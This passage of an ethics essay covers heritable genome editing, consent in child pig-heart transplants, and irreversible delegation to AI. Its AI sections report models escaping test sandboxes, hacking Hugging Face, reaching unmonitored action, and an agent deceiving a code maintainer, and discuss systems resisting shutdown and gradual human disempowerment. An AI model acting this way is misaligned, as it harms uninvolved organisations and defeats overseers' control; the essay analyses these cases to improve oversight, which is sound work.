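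He Jiankui told the Hong Kong summit that his team planned to follow the twins until they were 18 and hoped they would then agree to continue. They will turn 18 in October 2036, and asking them then was the right idea. But the plan relied on a team whose leader went to prison the year after the twins were born. A long-term study of children needs an institution that is independent of the original investigators and will outlast them.

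In 2022 the Chinese bioethicists Qiu Renzong and Lei Ruipeng proposed a government centre to look after the three children from He Jiankui's experiment. Doctors would regularly sequence the children's genomes and, when they grew up, test their embryos. He Jiankui, his university and the government would share responsibility for the children's health and welfare.

Critics objected that this would subject the children to unnecessary surveillance. A girl who goes to a special centre every year learns that people think something may be wrong with her, even if every test is normal. Repeated sequencing would probably also find harmless variants that nobody could interpret, which would worry the family needlessly. Doctors could instead offer ordinary paediatric care and test for a mutation only when the result might change her treatment. She should decide as an adult whether to test her future embryos.

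*Initial heritable genome editing* also raises the possibility of legally required monitoring. The public health argument for compulsory testing of pig-organ recipients doesn't apply here, because edited genes are not contagious. A woman with an edited genome might pass a harmful mutation to her child, but so might a woman with the gene for Huntington's disease, and governments don't require her to be tested.

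### Children with pig hearts

No child has yet received a gene-edited pig heart. EXPRESS, a pig-heart trial, will enrol only people aged 50 or older, according to *Advancing cardiac xenotransplantation*. Surgeons are interested in pig hearts for babies because very few human hearts are small enough. *Clinical and ethical considerations for pediatric cardiac xenotransplantation candidates* cites a registry in which 35 of 165 children with only one working pumping chamber, all listed for a transplant before any heart surgery, died waiting.

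A pig heart would probably serve as a bridge until a human one became available, but the evidence for this is still limited. Among 15 small baboons given pig hearts in an experiment, the median survival was 41 days, although one lived for more than two years. Researchers tried to replace the pig heart with a baboon heart in three of the animals. Only one survived the switch, and it lived for another 105 days.

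Children also face problems that adults do not. Merlocco and Hurst (2024), in *Challenges in Paediatric Xenotransplantation*, explain that some producers limit the growth of pig organs to keep them from becoming too big for an adult. A newborn triples in weight in a year and could quickly outgrow a heart limited in this way. Young children also have less developed immune systems, which may make them more susceptible to a pig virus and give the virus more opportunity to mutate. Merlocco and Hurst suggest that this uncertainty may favour developing the treatment in adults first.

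Parents would have to agree to lifelong monitoring as well as to the operation. *Paediatric xenotransplantation clinical trials and the right to withdraw* notes that the consequences of their decision remain as the child becomes old enough to give her own agreement, known as assent, and later to consent or refuse as an adult. On the FDA's schedule, a recipient who got her heart as a baby would give samples nine times before she turned 18. If she lived to 80, the schedule would include twelve more samplings that she had never promised to undergo, starting at 22.

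The sample at 17 might be the most awkward. Under English law, 16- and 17-year-olds can consent to medical treatment, and so can younger children who are mature enough. But *The legal framework empowering children under 18 to make decisions* (2012) points out that these younger children may not always be allowed to refuse it. English judges have overridden teenagers' refusals of life-saving treatment. Overriding a refusal of a blood test that mainly protects other people would be much harder to justify.

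The 2026 paper on paediatric heart candidates says doctors should keep revisiting the parents' permission, seek the child's assent as she develops, and seek her own consent to further research when she is legally old enough. It also distinguishes leaving the research from ending her clinical and public health responsibilities. At 18, she might refuse all further research but still refrain from donating blood and let her heart clinic test her for infections.

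That distinction is sensible, and many young adults would probably accept it, but it doesn't settle what happens if she refuses the infection tests too. The paper recommends that protocols explain how doctors will deal with later disagreement, but it doesn't propose an answer. There is less reason to hold her to the agreement than to hold an adult recipient to one, because she never made it. It also wouldn't be a true Ulysses contract, because her parents would be binding her rather than themselves.

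*Global Consultation for Clinical Xenotransplantation* (Hawthorne, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that researchers have not examined these questions enough. They still have time to do so before a child enrols.

### The rules on edited embryos

China tightened its rules after the He case. Its criminal law has banned implanting an edited embryo in a woman since 2021, with a sentence of up to seven years in the most serious cases. BioEdge's *China's revised regulation on human genome editing* describes broader rules on ethics review that the government issued in 2023. These cover research on fertilised eggs and embryos, and penalise faking an ethics review. The sociologist Joy Zhang is concerned that the rules do not reach private ventures. They also include broadly worded exemptions.

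A genuine ethics committee can still fail to protect children in a trial. In November 2026 Chinese state media reported on an investigation into a gene-editing trial in Shanghai in which a child had died. The trial tested a treatment for patients and did not involve embryos. According to The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial*, the hospital's committee had approved the trial despite insufficient safety evidence, and the consent documents had not highlighted the risk of death. Parents need to know about such a risk to protect their child.

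Japan already prohibited the reproductive use of edited embryos. In July 2026 it passed a law introducing its first penalties for implanting one, effective 24 July 2027, according to UA.News' *日本将对生殖系基因组编辑实施惩罚措施*. Basic research on embryos may continue under government supervision. In the United States, Congress bars the FDA from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so no such trial can lawfully begin.

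In May 2025 three organisations in the gene-therapy field called for a ten-year global moratorium on editing the human germline. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) says that such editing is still unsafe, that there is no compelling medical need for it and that governments lack the necessary regulations. The organisations also want to deny funding and academic rewards to scientists who go ahead without permission. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the call has no legal force. It is meant to guide legislatures.

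After Lulu and Nana's birth, Eric Lander and colleagues proposed a more flexible arrangement. According to *Genome editing with the CRISPR‐Cas system*, each country would ban clinical use for a fixed period. It could then allow a particular use after giving public notice, consulting internationally and establishing broad agreement among its citizens. Countries could reach different decisions.

The 2025 moratorium may well last longer than ten years. In November 2025 the same organisations said that scientists should first study several generations of edited primates (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). Macaques take about four years to mature, so the grandchildren of the first edited animals might only just have been born when the ten years ended. In August 2026 *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026),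 co-written by Hunt, the alliance's chief executive, still argued against any use for at least the next ten years.

The alliance's members include companies that develop gene therapies for patients who are already born, and a scandal over edited babies could damage their business. That gives them a motive to oppose embryo editing, but it doesn't weaken the evidence about mosaicism or off-target mutations.

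### The companies and their arguments

Several start-ups want to make embryo editing acceptable. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Preventive, in San Francisco, raised nearly $30 million in 2025. Its investors include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of Coinbase. Nucleus Genomics, which sells embryo screening, is funding academic research on germline editing and hopes eventually to sell the technology. Two other start-ups have closed, Bootstrap Bio because it ran out of money and Manhattan Genomics after a dispute between its founders.

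One of those founders, Cathy Tie, now runs Origin Genomics in New York. The company extracts stem cells from donated embryos and tests editing tools on them. In its launch statement, Origin Genomics promised independent ethics review and described itself as "solely focused on research". Tie told NPR that she hopes the data will persuade Congress to lift the ban on FDA review.

Tie argues that hundreds of millions of people have inherited diseases and that it would be unethical not to pursue a technology that could safely prevent them. But far fewer couples need editing, because most can already use embryo testing. If one parent has Huntington's disease, each embryo usually has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it, so the chance that all of five embryos are affected is about 3 per cent. If both parents are carriers of cystic fibrosis, the chance that all five are affected is about 0.1 per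 cent.

Those figures are less comforting for couples who produce only one or two embryos per round of IVF, or who lose the healthy one, as the Ezras did. Editing could give such couples more embryos to transfer. Patients treated with gene therapy can still pass on their mutations, as KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out, though most of them could use embryo testing too. There seems to be a medical need, but it is much smaller than Tie's argument implies.

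Nicole and Asaf Ezra have donated three affected embryos to Origin and invested in the company, so they have a reason to want the research to succeed. None of the donated embryos will become a child. But if Origin ever sought permission for a pregnancy, a couple who owned shares would need independent advice before accepting a risk for their child.

Other backers of embryo editing want more than disease prevention. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025 where about 100 people, including investors and scientists, discussed new reproductive technologies. Some wanted to engineer smarter and stronger people. Fyodor Urnov, the genome-editing scientist who criticised He Jiankui's manuscript, told NPR that he thinks the companies' real aim is to improve babies. Tie says Origin is interested only in healthy children.

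Parents who edit an embryo for intelligence can't claim to be preventing an illness, and the child would bear the risks of the edit even if it did nothing for her. If it did work, her parents might expect her to become a scientist because they had paid for the edit, and be disappointed if she became a carpenter. Feinberg's argument applies much more strongly to this kind of edit than to one that prevents Tay-Sachs.

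R. Alta Charo, a retired professor of law and bioethics, told NPR that she fears people will travel abroad for embryo editing. Parents who came home pregnant might hide the trip from their own doctor to avoid trouble. Their child would have no trial team to contact, and she might not learn about the editing until she was planning to have children.

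## When handing work or power to AI cannot be undone

A person whose parents had her genome edited cannot undo the edit. An organisation that hands a task to an AI system can usually take it back at first, but may be unable to years later. Some causes make reversal physically impossible, while others only make it expensive. Occasionally, someone has also given up the right to try.

| What makes the delegation hard to undo | Can anyone undo it? | Is anyone forbidden to undo it? |
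| --- | --- | --- |
| Published model weights | No, once other people have copies | Sometimes, because some licences are irrevocable |
| Lost human skill | Yes, while somebody can still teach it | No |
| An institution rebuilt around the system | Yes, at a cost that usually grows | Only if a law or contract forbids it |
| Competitors who keep going | Yes, but anyone who stops alone pays for it | No |
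| A system able to resist being stopped | Possibly not | No |

### Published model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can switch the model off. Although publishing the weights doesn't itself give the model a task, it lets other people do so with copies on their own machines, and the company can't stop them.

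Model weights can become public even when a company restricts their release. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies, but people who had already downloaded the weights could keep them.

A developer cannot undo the publication of a model's weights, but the licence determines whether it can withdraw permission to use them. In August 2025 OpenAI released two models under Apache 2.0, which grants users an "irrevocable" copyright licence. Other licences let the developer withdraw permission from a user who breaks the terms. The developer can then tell the user to delete the weights, but it has no practical way to check that the user has done so.

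Publishing a model is the delegation in the table most like surgery, because it is a deliberate act on a particular day that nobody can reverse. A developer therefore has the same reason as a surgeon to gather strong evidence first. Better models may soon make an old one unimportant, but if it could help someone build a weapon, it would be just as useful for that ten years later.

### Doctors who switch the AI off

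In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used such a tool performed without it.

The researchers examined records from four Polish centres for the three months before the AI tool was introduced and the three months after. They counted only the 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before the change (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 per cent). If patients were equally likely to have adenomas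 in both periods, the doctors missed them in about 60 more patients per thousand after the change.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small. A more serious weakness is that the researchers did not randomly assign centres or doctors to start using AI. According to the review, the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have varied with the season or been falling anyway. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance on the tool.

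The study did not test whether the doctors' performance recovered once they stopped using AI. It probably would with practice, since these doctors had learned to work without it. If so, their loss of skill takes effort to reverse but isn't permanent, and it may be worth accepting if the tool finds more adenomas when it is on.

The skill is harder to recover once a profession stops teaching it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop investing in abilities that they expect AI to replace, even before it can. Suppose doctors work for 30 years and a country stops teaching unassisted colonoscopy today. After ten years, about two thirds of the doctors who know how to do it would still be working. After 30 years none would, and new doctors would have to learn it from books and recordings, making mistakes that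 harmed patients.

### Institutions and competitors

Lock-in is the process by which a choice becomes hard to reverse once people have built on it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, attributes it less to technical superiority than to sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate with others. One of his examples is the width of railway tracks. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 favoured one width for new lines, but the Great Western Railway had already laid wider track. Lock-in made converting it slow and expensive, but the railway finished the job in 1892.

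An insurer that lets an AI system assess its claims might close the department that used to assess them and redesign its forms for the software. To go back, it would have to hire and train assessors and rebuild the old process while claims kept arriving. If it had signed a ten-year contract, it might also owe the supplier a fee for leaving. The insurer could still pay to do all this, so the delegation would be expensive to reverse but not irrevocable.

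Competition can make it even harder to take work back from AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to companies that cede control to AI systems, because the systems will eventually make faster and better decisions. States face similar pressure in defence. A firm that withdraws alone may lose its customers, but it might lose very little if all its rivals withdrew at the same time. An agreement between firms or a law that covered them all could therefore make withdrawal easier.

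Military commanders might lose control to AI without realising that there was anything to reverse. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could decline so subtly that nobody would detect it until people had already ceded their authority. An officer who approves each target a system recommends has formal control, but she may have very little actual control left if she has approved every recommendation for two years and no longer has time to check them.

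### Systems able to resist being stopped

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 provide some evidence about AI systems that escape their limits. In July, its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

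OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found a flaw that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored.

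No system in these cases prevented people from shutting it down. OpenAI contained the September incident and says it has fixed the flaws its agents found. But a system that can hide its actions and reach outside computers has some of the abilities it would need to resist shutdown. If it copied its own weights to a machine that nobody at the company knew about, the result would be much like publishing them.

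Such a delegation would be irreversible but not irrevocable, because the company would have every right to stop the system but no means of doing so. By contrast, a pig-organ recipient who has promised lifelong testing can easily stop being tested, but it is disputed whether she has the right to.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI also showed that a developer can still stop training. On 18 August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

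OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after the September incident and resumed on 1 October, 11 days later. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), it also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

These decisions are good evidence against the claim that competition already makes stopping impossible, because OpenAI accepted delays while its rivals could carry on. But the pauses were short and, in August at least, partial. Fortune reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

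The company also stopped at the easiest stage, when the models were still in training and few outsiders depended on them. Withdrawing a system that thousands of hospitals used every day would be much harder. The pauses therefore support keeping a model unreleased until the evidence is good, because its developer can most easily change its mind before release.

One of OpenAI's plans could make later pauses harder. The company expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. That may be the only way to keep up with very fast attackers. But if staff lost the ability to check this work, OpenAI would have handed those models part of its ability to pause.

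### How small delegations could add up

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI system tried to take it. Economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. A more important reason, they argue, is that these systems need people. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.

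If AI systems took over most of this work, a government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, much like governments that rely on oil revenue. It would also have less to fear from them, since human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd and automated weapons might not. Yet every manager who chose an AI system over an employee could have had a sensible reason.

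Trying to repair one part of society could weaken another. If the state paid an income to people whose labour nobody wanted, it would protect them from poverty but gain economic power over them. Companies enriched by automation could lobby against limits on it. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could suffer an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence, perhaps while still living comfortably, and that the process could plausibly end in human extinction.

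*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests this might begin with AI assistants. People will probably compete with colleagues who use them before they compete with independent AI systems. If those colleagues worked faster but let the assistant's output replace their own judgement, employers would reward them, and important work would gradually reflect human values less.

People can delegate a great deal to AI without making the handover irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. It notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals, the rules and who has authority. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.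 Similarly, an airline passenger chooses where to go without flying the plane.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, gives a more direct reply in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He thinks the most convincing versions of the argument either require misaligned AI, which pursues goals its users do not share, or end with a few people in charge. If wages disappeared, the income would go to the owners of capital, who are human, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned. He also finds it hard to see how the leaders of the main states and AI companies would all lose power, since there are few of them and they would have truthful AI advisers and strong reasons to cooperate. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He describes the post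 as rough notes.

Formal ownership might not protect those leaders as well as he expects. British officials still collect taxes in the name of the King, who has almost no say in how the government spends the money. But earlier kings lost their power through civil war and revolution, which everybody noticed. The dispute matters less to ordinary citizens, who could not take back their influence from a few dozen executives any more easily than from the executives' software.

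Davidson adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be very good, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and that a gradual problem gives society time to respond. Both points seem right, but the extra time helps only if people keep the skills and institutions they need to respond, and they may be gradually losing both.

Jedlička doubts that people would stay passive for long enough, and complains that the scenario includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. The writers won limits on how studios could use it, while the textile workers lost. Resistance shows that people have not consented, and it succeeds more often when employers still need the people who resist. Kulveit and colleagues explain convincingly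 how a society could, without ever deciding to, lose the ability to take back work or power from AI. They make a weaker case that this will leave every human powerless.

### The value of keeping an exit

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) studies decisions such as whether to build on wild land. If the builders might later learn that the land was worth more untouched, waiting has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. The OECD calls this quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain and there is a chance to learn more.

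Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to hand a service over to an AI system. In invented units, the change has a 70 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 30 per cent chance of losing 20. Running a trial first would use up 1 unit and show which outcome would follow.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commit now | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 | 1 |
| Run the trial, and leave if the result is bad | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 − 1 | 6 |
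| Run the trial, but become dependent before the result appears | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 − 1 | 0 |

The hospital should run the trial if it can act on the result. Being able to leave is worth 6, because it avoids a 30 per cent chance of losing 20. The trial costs 1, so the hospital is 5 better off than if it had committed at once. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the value of learning, here 6, from the net value of keeping the choice open, here 5.

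If the hospital loses the ability to leave before the result appears, the trial is worse than useless, because the hospital pays for information it cannot use. In practice, leaving may still be possible but uncertain or costly. If the hospital has probability *e* of still being able to leave when the result appears, the trial is worth 6*e*, which beats committing now if *e* is above one in six. If the hospital can certainly leave but has to pay *c* to do so, the trial is worth 6 − 0.3*c*, so it is still worth 3 when leaving costs 10.

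The colonoscopy study suggests that going back to working without AI can start to become harder before the tool's results are known. Detection without AI fell within three months, but a missed adenoma usually takes years to become a cancer. A hospital that waited for cancer rates before judging the tool might by then have few doctors who worked well without it. It could preserve the option of going back by having every doctor do some examinations without AI. In the invented example, this would be worthwhile as long as the resulting loss was less than 5.

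The hospital's calculation also depends on who bears the loss. If outsiders bore 17 of the 20, committing at once would be worth 6.1 to the hospital, while the trial would be worth only 6, so it would skip the trial.

### A decision without a date

A transplant has a date, a signed form and one patient, but delegation to AI often has none of these. Suppose a city's planning office has twelve officers who can assess building applications, and needs at least four to keep running without AI. In the first year an AI system drafts letters. In the second it recommends decisions, and the officers approve nearly all of them. Over eight years nine officers leave and the city replaces none of them, so the office has three left, one fewer than it needs to run without AI.

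The ninth departure makes the handover to AI irreversible, but nobody at the time decides that it should be. The manager who leaves the post empty is thinking about one salary, and the council is approving one year's budget. Even if everyone affected agreed to each step, they would not have agreed to the result, because nobody told them what the steps would add up to. Similarly, a patient who accepts ten X-rays on separate occasions has not consented to the total dose of radiation if no doctor mentioned it.

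Delegation to AI also differs from medical treatment in who bears the risk. A patient who consents accepts a risk mainly for herself, but a council that hands planning decisions to an AI system uses authority it holds on behalf of residents, who have to live with those decisions. The council's choice is therefore closer to public authorisation than to informed consent.

The medical model works better for delegations that happen on a specific date, such as publishing weights, signing a long contract or passing a law. For the rest, an institution can set a date. The city could require the council to vote, before the number of trained officers falls below five, on whether to give up the ability to work without the system. It could also switch the system off for one week a year to find out whether the office still functions.

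This would cost money, and a vote on every small use of AI would be absurd. Only steps that might be irreversible need a vote, and those are hard to identify in advance. Kulveit and colleagues say that researchers have yet to identify the tipping points beyond which human influence is in serious trouble. They propose tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. A government could use such measures to see that it was approaching a tipping point, but some official would need a duty to act on them.

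### Promising not to take the power back

A person or institution that hands power to an AI system can have good reasons to promise in advance not to interfere. Two countries might ask an AI system to monitor an arms treaty because neither trusts the other, and the arrangement would fail if either could switch the system off when it reported a violation. Both countries would then want to give up the right to take the power back.

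English law already lets people hand over a power they may later be unable to take back. With a lasting power of attorney, a woman can authorise her son to manage her money after she loses mental capacity. She must sign while she has capacity, and an independent person must certify that she understands the document and that nobody is pressuring her. She can revoke the power while she has capacity. After that, a court can remove her son if he misuses it.

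A valid commitment to an AI system would need at least as much protection. The principal should know what task it is handing over and have seen the system do it under realistic conditions. Someone with no stake in the sale should check that the principal understands the terms. The commitment should have an end date, and an outside body should be able to end it early, as the court can. In the treaty example, the two countries could each give up the power to switch the system off alone but keep the power to do it jointly. It is hard to think of a purpose that would require giving up the joint power too.

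The principal also needs a reason to trust its present judgement over its later one, as a psychiatric patient has when she signs a Ulysses contract. An institution usually knows least about an AI system when it first adopts it, so its later judgement should be better. This counts against binding the institution to keep using the system.

Dependence could still distort that later judgement. Staff who have never worked without the system may be unable to imagine doing so, and managers might ask the system whether to renew it. Both would make the institution too willing to carry on, so it is more sensible for a Ulysses contract to commit it to stopping. OpenAI has such a rule for its own training. Staff are expected to pause an activity if monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Pausing by mistake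 wastes some time, but it might do far less harm than continuing by mistake.

But OpenAI wrote that rule and can rewrite it. Ulysses stayed bound because his crew would not untie him. Similarly, a company's promise to stop would be more than an intention only if an outside body could enforce it.

### Whether a principal may bind its successors

A minister who makes a permanent commitment binds mostly other people, because she will leave office and her successors will have to keep it. Mill's objection to selling oneself into slavery was about a man giving up his own liberty, but the minister would be giving up other people's.

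Courts have sometimes refused to let governments make commitments that later governments cannot undo. In 1867 Mississippi's legislature sold a company the right to run a lottery for 25 years, but a new state constitution soon banned lotteries. The lottery's operators argued that the state had to honor the deal. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), the US Supreme Court ruled against them and held that no legislature can bargain away public health or public morals.

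Governments bind their successors to debts. A 30-year loan for a bridge obliges people who were children when the government borrowed the money, and few think this illegitimate, since those people also get to use the bridge. They can end the obligation by repaying the loan. A reasonable rule for AI would similarly let a government leave its successors with a bill for ending a contract, provided the bill is not ruinous, but would not let it take away their power to end the contract. A law that made an AI system's rulings final forever would break this rule, and a later legislature should feel free to repeal it.

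A government that publishes a model's weights binds its successors without passing any law, because no later government can recall them. Parents who use germline editing make the same kind of decision for their child. In both cases, it seems right to require that the people who inherit the result benefit enough and that there is no safer way to provide that benefit.

In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated that every law should expire after 19 years so that none would bind successors permanently. Madison replied that the living owe something for the improvements they inherit, and that laws that kept expiring would leave people unsure of their rights. An expiry date on a delegation to AI is useful because it forces somebody to decide again, but it has to come while the successors can still refuse to renew it. A 19-year limit would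 not have helped the city's planning office, which lost its ability to work without the system in year eight.

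## AI risks that fall on people who did not choose them

In the summer of 2026, AI agents in cybersecurity tests reached people and organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out many steps on its own. Before an agent is released to the public, developers and government testers check whether it can break into computer systems, usually with some of the model's safeguards switched off.

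### People outside the tests

On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had accessed some of its internal datasets and several credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker was a system of AI agents, but the company could not tell whose. It rebuilt the affected machines, reported the break-in to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

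The agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the start of the break-in to 11 July. On 20 July OpenAI traced it to its own tests, and by the 21st it had told Hugging Face and the public. By then Hugging Face had gone at least five days without knowing who had attacked it. In late May an OpenAI team had seen an agent using the internet without permission, and *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed several such warning signs.

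Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six that led to break-ins at three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In the worst case, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. The earliest incidents were in April, so at least one organisation had probably gone about three months without knowing.

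The third case came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 test runs, in ten of which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of an open-source project, the person who decides which changes to accept into software that anyone can use. The agent tried to get harmful code approved, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no harm from any of the incidents, but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

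| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests | UK AI Security Institute's tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who was affected | Hugging Face and other online services | Three organisations | A maintainer and other users of GitHub, a site for sharing code |
| Who authorised the test | OpenAI | Anthropic, working with the testing company Irregular | The institute |
| Internet access | Blocked, but the agents got around the controls | Open by mistake | Allowed on purpose |
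| When those affected heard | By 21 July, ten days after the break-in began | Two on 27 July; Anthropic was still trying to reach the third on 30 July | Before the institute published its report on 4 August |
| What changed | Monitoring of the most capable models in every test that uses tools, and clearer rules on who can stop a run | No internet access by default, and live monitoring, for outside testers too | Staff must justify internet access, and live monitoring |

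Six of the 141,006 runs involved break-ins, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company could expect about four more break-ins in another 100,000 runs, even though the risk would seem negligible to an engineer starting a single test. The organisations at risk had no way of knowing that anyone was taking this chance with their systems.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Intent may matter in a prosecution, but Hugging Face did not consent to the breach, even if it was accidental.

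### What an ethics committee would have required

An American ethics committee might well have decided that it had nothing to review, since Hugging Face's servers are not human subjects. The agent also looked into the project's maintainers and interacted with one of them, and the institute then studied what happened. There is a stronger case for calling that maintainer a human subject, but the institute could reply that it was studying the agent.

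A discouraging precedent dates from 2020, when researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed changes to the maintainers of Linux, the open-source operating system, to see whether they would notice. The university's ethics board concluded that this was not research on humans. The maintainers disagreed, and in 2021 they stopped accepting contributions from the university.

If a committee had considered bystanders, as Kimmelman and others have proposed for medical trials, it would have asked OpenAI for a test that could not reach people on the internet and evidence that the barrier worked, rather than for everyone's consent. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic and Irregular had also misunderstood each other about whether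 the machines were online. A committee might have discovered this by asking each of them to show how the environment was sealed.

It would also have wanted someone to watch the test and stop it if necessary. OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning did not cover these tests, although the company says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic mostly reviewed samples of its tests afterwards. The institute noticed the behaviour through its general security monitoring, three days after it began.

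The institute's test would have been the hardest to approve, since it deliberately allowed internet access. The institute had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models and says it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. American ethics boards generally review riskier studies at least once a year, which would be too slow here, so each more capable model should trigger a new review.

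If a test needs outside targets, getting their consent is practical. Security firms already get a company's written permission before they try to break into its systems, and the institute could have recruited maintainers to run a mock project. The test would lose some realism, because people who expect an attack are more careful.

### Why nobody can sign for everyone else

Users who accept the terms of an AI service make an agreement about their own dealings with the company. Someone who lets an agent manage their email can accept the risk that it deletes their messages, but can't accept the risk that it deceives the people it writes to, because those people bear that risk. A company's decision to release a model can't replace the consent of the people it puts at risk either. The directors' authority to risk shareholders' money doesn't allow them to put a hospital's computers at risk.

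Living with a technology can count as consent only if people have a way to refuse it. Declining to use OpenAI's products would not have protected Hugging Face from OpenAI's agents.

The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger argued in the 1980s that engineering is a form of social experiment and needs informed consent. Where individuals could not easily be identified, they would have accepted consent from a proxy group with similar interests and exposure. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), Ibo van de Poel accepts that new technologies are experiments but does not accept that consent is the right test for them. He points out that the proxy group would have to decide unanimously, which would let one member block everything, or by majority, which would hardly be informed consent. And with a new technology, the information a rational person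 would need to decide may not exist yet.

Van de Poel starts from what the engineer David Collingridge called the control dilemma. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't know what it will do. Once the effects are clear, so many people depend on it that changing it is hard. Van de Poel would rather introduce the technology gradually and learn from what happens than try to predict the effects earlier, as most approaches do. He would allow this subject to sixteen conditions, which he derives from the principles behind medical research ethics.

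| Principle | Conditions for introducing an experimental technology |
| --- | --- |
| Avoiding harm | 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits<br>2. Monitoring that respects privacy<br>3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop<br>4. Risks contained as far as reasonably possible<br>5. Deliberate, gradual scaling up<br>6. Flexibility, and no lock-in<br>7. No undermining of society's resilience |
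| Doing good | 8. A reasonable expectation of social benefit<br>9. Clear responsibilities for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment |
| Respecting autonomy | 10. Subjects are informed<br>11. Democratically legitimate bodies approve<br>12. Subjects can influence the experiment<br>13. Subjects can withdraw |
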